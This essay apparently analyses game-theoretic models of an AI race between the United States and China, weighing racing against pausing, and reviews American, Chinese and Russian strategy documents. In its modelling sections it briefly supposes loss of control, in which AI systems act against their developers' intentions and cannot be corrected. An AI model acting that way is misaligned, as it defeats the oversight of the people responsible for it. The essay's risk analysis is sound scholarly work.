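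The first atomic bomb illustrates how a race becomes more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the remaining work would take. Their government spent heavily, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first nuclear test even though the physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. The example fits the model, but fear of a German bomb grew over the same years, and nobody can separate the two effects from a single case.

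The historical evidence on openness is also thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the space race with South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet Union publicly launched a satellite in 1957 and the United States hurried to follow four months later, while South Africa's programme set off no race. But South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built nuclear weapons even if they had known about the programme.

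If the theory is right, openness about AI would do the most good early, while nobody knows what will work, and could do harm near the end of the race. This counts against the faster, more transparent race that Sarah Kreps favours in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, because that transparency would come just when two close rivals had the most to gain by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, as it could if both states ran dangerous experiments during the race. Each state then receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both take fewer precautions. They suggest that democracies may weigh disasters more heavily than autocracies do, but a democracy facing a careless autocracy still lowers its own standards in response.

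### What waiting is worth

In these models a state can decide only how carefully to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. That country gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *k*, which covers misuse, war between great powers and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them.

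Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma only when (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) is greater than the shared danger, *k*. When it is smaller, the game is a trust game. This product is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the extra chance of being first multiplied by what being first is worth. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then brings 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If *k* is 1, both countries accelerate and each ends up with 6, when each could have had 7 if both had held back. If *k* is 2, a country does best to hold back as long as the other does.

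In this model no country wants to hold back alone. Once one accelerates, both incur the loss *k* even if the other holds back, so the other might as well compete for the prize. Treating *k* as the same either way is a strong assumption, because a careful country that won anyway would presumably make a disaster less likely.

Abraham and colleagues then spread the game over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and meanwhile both countries collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. If each country must pick a pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

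((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *k*] < interim return from mutual restraint − interim return from accelerating alone.

They conclude that restraint is easier when countries expect AGI to take longer, because interim returns then matter more. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma. With *k* = 1, the square bracket equals 0.2. Restraint must earn at least 0.2 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, but only 0.02 more if the chance is one in ten.

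In the trust game, the effect is reversed. With *k* = 2, the bracket equals −0.8. When AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, restraint survives even if accelerating alone would earn up to 0.8 more per round. When the chance is one in ten, a gain of about 0.09 is enough to end restraint. A government that sees AGI as distant gives more weight to near-term profits, and faster development may well be more profitable. Long timelines therefore help only if caution is more profitable in the meantime.

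Countries can do better if they respond to each other's past behaviour. For example, each could hold back until the other accelerates, then accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this arrangement can last as long as mutual restraint earns more per round than mutual acceleration. It fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished for cheating in that round, so both cheat, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first. It also fails if countries can't detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore put much weight on verification, which Vaynman and Volpe think AI makes very difficult.

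### When loss of control is worse than losing

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, a state that regards its rival's victory as the worst possible outcome has nothing more to fear from a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its mathematics is simple enough to check. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

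Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Five quantities describe their situation.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap, Δ | How far one state leads in computing power, research and resources | 0 (equal rivals) |
| Winner's advantage, *W* | How much worse a safe loss is than a safe win; a safe loss is worth 1 − *W* | 1, then 0.7 |
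| Cost of loss of control, *C* | How bad an uncontrolled superintelligence is for both states, where a safe win is worth 1 | Varies |
| Technological uncertainty, σ | How unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, which gives the weaker side a chance | 0.1 |
| Safety level, *s* | The chance that the winner keeps control of its system | 1 if it paused, 0.85 if it raced |

A state's expected payoff is

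P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *s* is its own safety level and *r* is its rival's. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half for equal rivals. A state that races against a pausing rival gains ground as if its lead had grown by 1 − *s*, or 0.15. This raises an equal rival's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

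"Pausing" here means slowing down enough to remove all risk. If both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so each expects a payoff of 0.5 when *W* is 1. The table shows one state's expected payoff for three values of *C*, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
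| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing, whether or not its rival races, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 4, a state does best to match its rival's choice, so they are in a trust game. At *C* = 10, a state does best to pause even if its rival races, because its own racing would add too much to the danger.

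The exact switching points come from setting the payoffs equal. Write *b* for (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 here, and *L* for a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 0.5. A state pauses if its rival pauses when

*C* > [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × *L* − 1,

and it pauses even if its rival races when

*C* > [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*b*) − 1) × *L* − 1.

For equal rivals with *W* = 1, the two thresholds are 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6 and 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9. The paper's derivation of the second threshold has a sign error in an intermediate line, but the final formula follows correctly from the payoffs.

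| Equal rivals | Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* exceeds | Pauses even if the rival races, when *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, *s* = 0.85 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1, *s* = 0.85 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2, *s* = 0.85 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, *s* = 0.95 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller, because there is less to win, and when uncertainty is greater, because cutting corners gives a less certain lead. The last row shows the effect of making racing less risky. The model uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained from it, so a state that accepts a 5 per cent risk also gains less ground. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent figure on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest of these, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as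 extinction or a permanent loss of control. The surveys covered AI in general and did not measure how much danger racing adds.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable.

In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both states race. For equal rivals with *W* = 1, this happens when *C* is below 1.6. In Trust, where *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9 for the same rivals, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both race and one in which both pause. In Safe Harmony, where their *C* is above 8.9, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

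Subversion arises only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has a gap of 0.2, which gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both race or both pause. By racing while the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races and the leader pauses anyway, because it would rather risk losing than add to the danger. With *C* at 2, two equal rivals could agree to pause, but a clear leader would pause while the laggard raced. At these settings the trust game disappears altogether once the gap exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than a laggard can make up by racing.

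Earlier work is more reassuring about laggards. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a risky technology before learning to control it. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result, in which a wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies but lowers it between milder rivals. Whether a large lead is safe therefore depends on how badly the laggard expects the leader to treat it.

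### How much trust a trust game needs

The four worlds show where a mutual pause could last, but not how easily two suspicious governments could reach one. The same payoffs determine how confident a state must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too, and that threshold depends on *C*. With equal rivals and *W* = 1, a state that puts *C* at 2 needs to be about 79 per cent sure. At *C* = 4 it needs to be about 31 per cent sure, and at *C* = 8 only 3 per cent.

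So two states can be in a trust game and still have good reasons to race. If *C* is just above the threshold, modest doubts about the rival are enough to make racing the better choice, but if *C* is well above it, a government would pause even if it thought its rival would probably race. Raising leaders' estimates of *C* can therefore partly substitute for verification.

### What the models leave out

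Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision but concede that a real race is a sequence of moves. In such a sequence, they expect a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead. Whether repetition encourages restraint depends on what happens between rounds. Repetition can help in the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, where countries earn money between rounds and can punish each other for cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, models the United States and China and finds that repeated play makes matters worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first. In Root's basic game, cooperation yields the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other. Cooperation may become possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for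 both sides.

Repeated moves also make bargains possible. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, describes a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side keeps it only as long as it benefits from it. The single-decision models cannot represent such a pact because they allow only racing or restraint.

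A pause would probably be harder to sustain with more than two capable states. Roussel and colleagues justify their two-player game by noting that few countries have the computing power and talent for superintelligence, but they expect more players to narrow the conditions under which a pause can last. A pause between Washington and Beijing would be worth less to both if a third state could keep developing the technology, perhaps by building on the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish.

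Private companies fit the models even less well. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, but companies also race each other, for revenue and prestige as well as national power. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the company's AI staff that working 60-hour weeks was the way to win the race to AGI. Two companies in the same country could be in a prisoner's dilemma over market share while their government was in a trust game with its rival. Elections complicate things further because, as Roussel and colleagues note, a party trying to keep power may prefer short-term policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

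The most serious omission may be that leaders can misjudge *C*. Roussel and colleagues treat it as known, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the dangers alike. Suppose *C* is really 4, and one leader understands this while the other believes it is 1. The second leader will race whatever the first does. The first would have paused if the second had, but now does better to race. One leader's mistake is enough to turn a trust game into a race, and the better-informed leader can prevent the race only by changing the other's mind. An unfounded belief that the other leader is complacent would have the same effect.

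### Which game the United States and China are playing

People often claim that the two countries are trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments which took AI seriously enough to worry about safety would also see that military predominance was at stake, so any agreement would be unstable. The online essay on the prisoner's dilemma quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who makes a sharper version of the argument. Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and that a state that honoured a treaty while its rival cheated would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that agreement would make sense only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

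The essay assumes that nothing changes if nobody builds, and that a state which builds alone either wins or loses control. Building alone is then worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of winning exceeds the chance of catastrophe times its harm. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe reaches 50 per cent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. A commenter objects that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, particularly to leaders who hope that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. The author doubts that heads of government think this way but allows that company executives might.

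How much a state would suffer by losing the race does not affect the switching point, because that point concerns a state whose rival has stopped, and such a state is in no danger of losing. But a state that fears losing more will pause only if it is more confident that its rival will stop, and this may be the sounder part of Ash's argument.

An undated article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the pessimistic view that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where both understand that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's victory more. It argues that because everyone shares the risk of extinction and only the winner gets the prize, it is rational to ignore the risk. But a risk shared with others still falls on the state that takes it, so ignoring it is rational only for a government that sees defeat as about as bad as extinction. In Roussel and colleagues'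 terms, that government has set *C* close to zero and *W* at 1. Some governments might, but the article needs to defend this assumption about their values.

Section 2's findings about a decisive advantage bear on *W*. If China and Russia could preserve a secure second strike, the loser of an AI race would be weaker and poorer but not at the winner's mercy, and *W* would be well below 1. For equal rivals at the settings above, once *W* falls below about 0.39, each state prefers to pause if the other does, even if it assumes *C* is zero. The case for a prisoner's dilemma rests on the most extreme predictions of what superintelligence could do for its owner. People who make those predictions often also expect superintelligence to be very hard to control, which raises *C*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also classifies the race as a trust problem, partly for this reason.

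The current American capability lead of two or three months is also close enough to parity for a trust game to exist. A much larger lead could move the two countries into Subversion.

But governments act on what they believe about *C*, and the evidence about those beliefs is weaker. Roussel and colleagues cite the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and drew more than 30,000 signatures, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. These show that concern spread among experts and the public and that governments were willing to sign general statements, but not that any president or general secretary would give up a lead because of that concern. Several of these signs also date from 2023 and 2024,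 before the White House published its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*. Roussel and colleagues themselves judge that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

The underlying game is most likely a trust game, or close to one, and the two governments are behaving as if it were a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues hold a conditional version of this view, in which the two countries are locked in a race if both think the benefits of being first outweigh the dangers and could cooperate if both came to think the opposite. RAND researchers quoted in one of its newsletters expect that some cooperation would leave both countries better off, but only after deliberate diplomacy. A leader who puts *C* at about 2 would need that diplomacy to produce close to 80 per cent confidence that the other side had really paused.

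## What the United States, China, Russia and others say they want

A government trying to judge whether its rival would hold back can start with the rival's published strategy documents. Officials write these for voters, legislators and allies as well as adversaries, and a government that planned to dominate the world would have little reason to announce it. But officials also use the documents to guide budgets and tell the armed forces what to prepare for, so foreign planners study them. Between July 2025 and August 2026 the US government published five that bear on AI or military power, and their demands on China differ.

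### A balance of power and a race for dominance

The broadest American statement is the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025). In it the Trump administration rejects the "ill-fated concept" of global domination for the United States and promises to work with allies to stop any other country from dominating the world or, in some cases, a region. Political scientists call this balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to offset a stronger state.

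The administration wants the world's most powerful and technologically advanced military, and aims to restore a military balance in Asia that is "favorable to the United States" rather than an even one. It insists on American pre-eminence in the Western Hemisphere and says it will keep outside competitors from stationing forces or owning vital assets there. A Chinese reader will notice that Washington claims in its own region the position it intends to deny China in Asia.

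The language on AI is blunter. In his epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's opening lines (reproduced in Asia Times) predict that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. The White House compares this contest to the space race, which the United States won without gaining the ability to disarm the Soviet Union.

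A rival could accept American economic dominance more easily than military dominance, and much of the American case for winning is economic. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that winning means making the best technology, turning American-led systems into the global default and securing the supply chains. None of these goals would disarm a rival, but foreign militaries still have to plan for the military benefits that the White House expects to follow.

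The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) gives the best indication of how large a lead the administration wants. It seeks "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, and a "competitive advantage" in military AI. The more modest phrase for AI may reflect how quickly the field changes. The strategy also lists AGI as a development that could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats", and it treats leadership as insurance, because the leading country is less likely to be surprised by a breakthrough elsewhere. A government that wanted only safety could reason this way, but its rival would still see a country trying to get ahead.

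The August strategy rules out halting technological progress but accepts "cooperative mutual restraint" in some areas. Its examples include the bans on biological and chemical weapons and on stationing weapons of mass destruction in outer space, but not AI.

The most important question for Beijing and Moscow is whether Washington would leave them a secure second strike. Read literally, the documents suggest that it would not. In the National Security Strategy, the White House says it wants no adversary to be able to hold America at risk. In the August strategy, it says it intends to deny every adversary the ability to do the country significant harm without first fighting its armed forces. Any Chinese or Russian missile that can reach an American city is an obstacle to both aims. The administration hopes to advance them with the Golden Dome missile shield.

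Other passages suggest the opposite. The White House conceded in August that making a system impervious is "rarely affordable", and the Pentagon wants to talk to China's armed forces about strategic stability, a term that usually implies each side can still retaliate. The more sweeping sentences probably express a hope. Planners in Beijing can't be sure of that, so their cautious response would be to build more missiles.

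### A peace that China could accept

The *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), released on 23 January by the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, concludes that a "decent peace" is possible on terms favourable to Americans that China "can also accept and live under". The department writes that it does not aim to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, but to ensure that neither China nor anyone else can dominate the United States or its allies. It believes this requires neither regime change nor an existential struggle. *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026), from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds that the strategy differs notably from past administrations in how it discusses China but still stresses deterrence.

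The Pentagon expects the Indo-Pacific to account for more than half of the world economy soon, and warns that a state that dominated the region could block American access to it. To prevent this, it plans a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. Denial means convincing a government that its attack would fail, rather than threatening to punish it afterwards. If Chinese leaders conclude that they could not win a war there, they should prefer peace, and Trump can bargain with them from strength. The Pentagon also wants more contact between American and Chinese forces, to avoid accidents and calm crises.

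Colby (2026), in *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby, Under Secretary of War for Policy*, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March that the United States does not need to dominate the Indo-Pacific, only to keep anyone else from doing so, and that it does not seek to change China's form of government. He called this a "reasonable offer" and asked Congress to help keep forces ready in case opponents "spurn" it.

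By Jervis's reasoning, a pure denial defence would reassure China. Forces that can only block an invasion along a chain of islands do not threaten Chinese cities, so China could accept them without becoming less safe. But the Pentagon also wants to be able to strike anywhere in the world from American soil. One page after it first mentions a decent peace, it presents the bombing of Iran's nuclear programme as a model for such strikes. Chinese officers responsible for their country's nuclear weapons are likely to take that example seriously.

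How much China would have to concede depends mostly on Taiwan, which Beijing claims and has not ruled out taking by force. The Department of War does not mention Taiwan in its passages on China, but the island sits on the First Island Chain, so a successful denial defence would prevent its conquest for as long as the defence lasted. Chinese leaders could keep their form of government, their trade and, it seems, their nuclear forces, but they would have to give up military predominance in their own region. The passages contain no terms on AI either, so Beijing cannot tell from the offer whether it would also have to accept second place in AI.

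The sharpest objection comes from *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which the National Institute for Public Policy published in July 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) accept that the United States can build forces that frustrate China's plans, but they argue that the Communist Party's own calculations will determine whether deterrence works. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

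They are right logically, since a peace needs the consent of both sides. But the objection is weaker than it seems, because the Pentagon claims only that such a peace is possible, and Colby openly acknowledges that it could be refused. The more serious weakness is that the Pentagon offers no evidence of what Beijing would accept. It cites no Chinese statement or past bargain, and it does not spell out the terms.

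Dodge and Hochberg have a similar problem, because they infer China's goals from its investments, which are ambiguous evidence of motive. They also distrust China's support for AI arms control, because they think Beijing expects American law to enforce any treaty inside the United States while China cheats, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. They argue that China, being behind, gains whenever everyone else slows down. But a trailing country that feared the leader would also want limits, so China's support for them is consistent with either motive.

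They propose that the United States deny AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible and move as quickly as it can. If China's aims are fixed, that may be the best policy available. But if those aims depend partly on fear, China would be more likely to refuse these terms than the Pentagon's, because it would have to accept lasting technological inferiority as well as being blocked from taking Taiwan.

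The Human Security Centre, a British think tank, doubts that the original offer is generous. It reads the call to stop anyone from dominating the region as a demand that China tolerate a status quo that benefits the United States. It cites reports that officials toned down a more aggressive earlier draft to improve economic relations. It also mentions speculation that Washington is buying time to deal with shortages of munitions and shipyard capacity.

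If that speculation is right, the offer may last only until American factories catch up. Even if it is wrong, Beijing faces a commitment problem, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. American policy also changes quickly. Dodge and Hochberg note that Trump's first administration treated China as one of the main challengers to the existing order, whereas his second stresses the economic side of the rivalry. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026), the calmer language is unlikely to last, because Beijing clearly does not see the relationship as almost exclusively economic and a crisis over Taiwan could make great-power competition drive American policy again.

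### The military's AI strategy and the Super Intelligence Force

On 9 January 2026, two weeks before the Defense Strategy came out, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Its aim is "Military AI Dominance", although the Defense Strategy disclaims any wish to dominate China. Hegseth may see no contradiction, since a military can dominate a technology without trying to dominate a rival. Beijing still has reason to wonder which document guides the armed forces.

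Hegseth describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". He wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", so that developers cannot impose restrictions of their own. He orders seven projects meant to set the pace. One of them, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years. Another, Project Grant, would replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure".

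Hegseth's statement about risk is the most relevant to the race. He writes that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He doesn't estimate either risk. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, he assumes that an AI failure would do little harm compared with falling behind. He is writing about adopting existing models, where a failure might ruin a mission or kill people, so the statement doesn't show how he would weigh the dangers of superintelligence. Still, it gives rivals little reason to expect that Washington would ever pause.

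The newest American body, the Super Intelligence Force, starts from a similar premise. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its task is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that its members have 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. They will also look at how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents.

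The Force has a mandate to consider risks, but Clayton has already told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." The other named leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the federal personnel office. None of them is a diplomat, although their report could shape what Washington is willing to offer other countries.

An order Trump issued five days before the announcement made "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI in general. A foreign official who missed that order could take the Force's name to mean that the United States had a national programme to build superintelligence, which Trump has not announced.

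### Chips and partners

Washington protects its lead mainly by controlling exports of the chips that train and run advanced AI. It has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since 2022. The Biden administration also issued an "AI Diffusion Rule" that would have limited exports to much of the rest of the world, but Trump's Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

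The controls have gaps. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over AI servers that contained restricted chips from the American company Nvidia. A Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations trying to use restricted chips through cloud services, which does not require importing them. Dodge and Hochberg describe both cases in a part of their paper that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote and they edited, but they cite press reports for both. In November 2026 Washington issued a rule on data centres in third countries, where Chinese customers could otherwise rent such chips. Such rules draw the host governments into the rivalry.

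Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that chokepoints in chip technology have a half-life of five to ten years, and they think ten years is achievable only with proper enforcement. Even five years is far longer than American models' lead, which is two or three months according to The Cipher Brief article. This makes the controls valuable to Washington and hard for Beijing to accept. The Pentagon's promise not to strangle China fits a denial defence, which blocks one use of China's strength, better than it fits chip controls, which slow the growth of that strength.

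The United States is also organising other suppliers through Pax Silica, which it founded in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to secure the supply chains AI depends on. In the founding declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, the members affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Helberg said more bluntly, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, that opponents were using dependency "as a leash".

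The group grew quickly. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported in June that 35 countries had signed a declaration on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group. He notes that critics find it unfocused and centred on the United States, that its commitments are not binding, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

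On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration, according to VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster. The signatories call for coordinated action against economic coercion, supply chain disruptions and "non-market policies", a phrase American officials often use about China. They promise to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks that supply chains need. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips, take part in Pax Silica but are not among the signatories.

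The State Department said when it launched Pax Silica that it did not mean to isolate any one country, but Chinese officials do not accept this. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. Her answer was restrained. It came days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet, and she added that the two governments remained in touch about the meeting.

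### China's rejection of hegemony

Mao's wording was similar to earlier Chinese statements. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government objected to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it asked states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage or damage the strategic balance. Both texts predate the American strategies of 2025 and 2026.

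China also wants to write the rules for AI. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to set the rules while talking about cooperation. They may be right, but the White House says openly that it wants American AI standards to drive the world forward, and both governments promise that everyone will benefit.

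The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that it would never seek hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence, and officials have often repeated the pledge. In official Chinese usage, hegemony usually means bullying weaker states, not merely being the strongest, so the pledge does not limit Chinese forces. The American rejection of global domination does not limit American forces either, since the White House sees no conflict between that position and having the world's most powerful military.

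China's leaders aim to modernise the armed forces by 2035 and to make them "world-class" by the middle of the century. Their plan includes what Chinese strategists call intelligentization, which means building AI into weapons, command and logistics. Earlier reforms introduced machines and then digital networks. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. The US Department of War judges that China has carried out a military build-up of historic speed, scale and quality, often at the expense of domestic priorities, and that it could afford to spend more.

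The Pentagon has its own reasons to stress the threat, but few analysts dispute that China's build-up is large. It is less clear what the build-up shows about China's aims. Forces that could take Taiwan would worry Japan and the Philippines even if Beijing wanted nothing beyond Taiwan. China's intelligentization also closely resembles what Hegseth ordered in January 2026, so anyone who sees a bid for hegemony in one programme should see it in the other.

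Dodge and Hochberg contrast Li's call for cooperation with an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed a few months later, in November 2025. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. The group attacked about thirty targets, including technology companies and government bodies, and got into roughly four. The contrast is embarrassing for Beijing, but it is weak evidence that China seeks hegemony, because most governments that can spy on their rivals do so.

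The bluntest Chinese statement about American dominance came from Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank. Gao has no authority to commit the government. "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," he told the Penang Peace Dialogue in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), which relays the *South China Morning Post*. He accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" and said that Beijing would keep strengthening its own position. Taken literally, "any country" would include China, but he did not say how others could hold China to that.

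Gao mentioned two ways to keep the United States from dominating. China's focus on open-source AI could make an American lead harder to exploit, because anyone can obtain and run the models. China also controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and many weapons, and Gao suggested that this could limit Washington's ability to turn advances in AI into military capabilities. Control of rare earths seems the more effective of the two. If Fearon is right that the hard part is turning designs into working weapons, a country that controls essential materials can slow a rival's efforts to turn a lead in AI into a lead in arms. Neither measure involves attacking anyone, so Gao's "never allow" is much milder than it sounds, and official Chinese statements are milder still.

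### Russia and strategic parity

Russian President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world, and that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly. In 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. But Russia has little capacity to compete at the frontier of AI, so it can do much less than China to prevent either outcome.

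Russia relies on its nuclear weapons and on what its officials call strategic parity, meaning rough nuclear equality with the United States. Under the nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024, it reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an adversary's actions against critical state or military facilities would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. An AI-assisted cyberattack on Russian command networks could meet this condition, even without nuclear weapons or explosives. No American or Chinese statement discussed here sets as explicit a limit on how a rival may use a technological lead, and Russia can make this threat without catching up in AI.

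American planners accept part of this picture. The Department of War calls Russia a "persistent but manageable" threat to NATO's eastern members. It compares Russia's $2 trillion economy with the $26 trillion combined economy of NATO's non-US members, and concludes that Moscow is in no position to seek hegemony in Europe. It also acknowledges that Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and is modernising it. In its passage on Russia, the department does not offer the kind of decent peace it offers China. It leaves the war in Ukraine, and the peace that follows, mainly to the Europeans.

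### What allies and middle powers can choose

Most governments have no prospect of leading in AI and must decide how closely to align with a country that might. The White House says their choice is between an American-led world and a "parallel one" under the influence of countries on the other side of the world.

The Department of War wants allies everywhere to meet the standard NATO adopted at The Hague in 2025 of spending 5 per cent of GDP on security, including 3.5 per cent on core military spending. It also wants South Korea and wealthy European allies to take the lead in their own conventional defence. In return, it offers "model allies" arms sales, intelligence and industrial cooperation. The White House adds the prospect of better commercial terms and shared technology for countries that also align their export controls with American ones.

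Many governments accept American military predominance because they fear a nearer power more. Colby argues that American strategy suits many Asian countries, including some that are not formal allies, because it helps them decide their own futures. This is probably the best argument that other states can tolerate one state's military predominance, since a distant power that keeps a neighbour from dominating a region may leave smaller states with more freedom than they would otherwise have.

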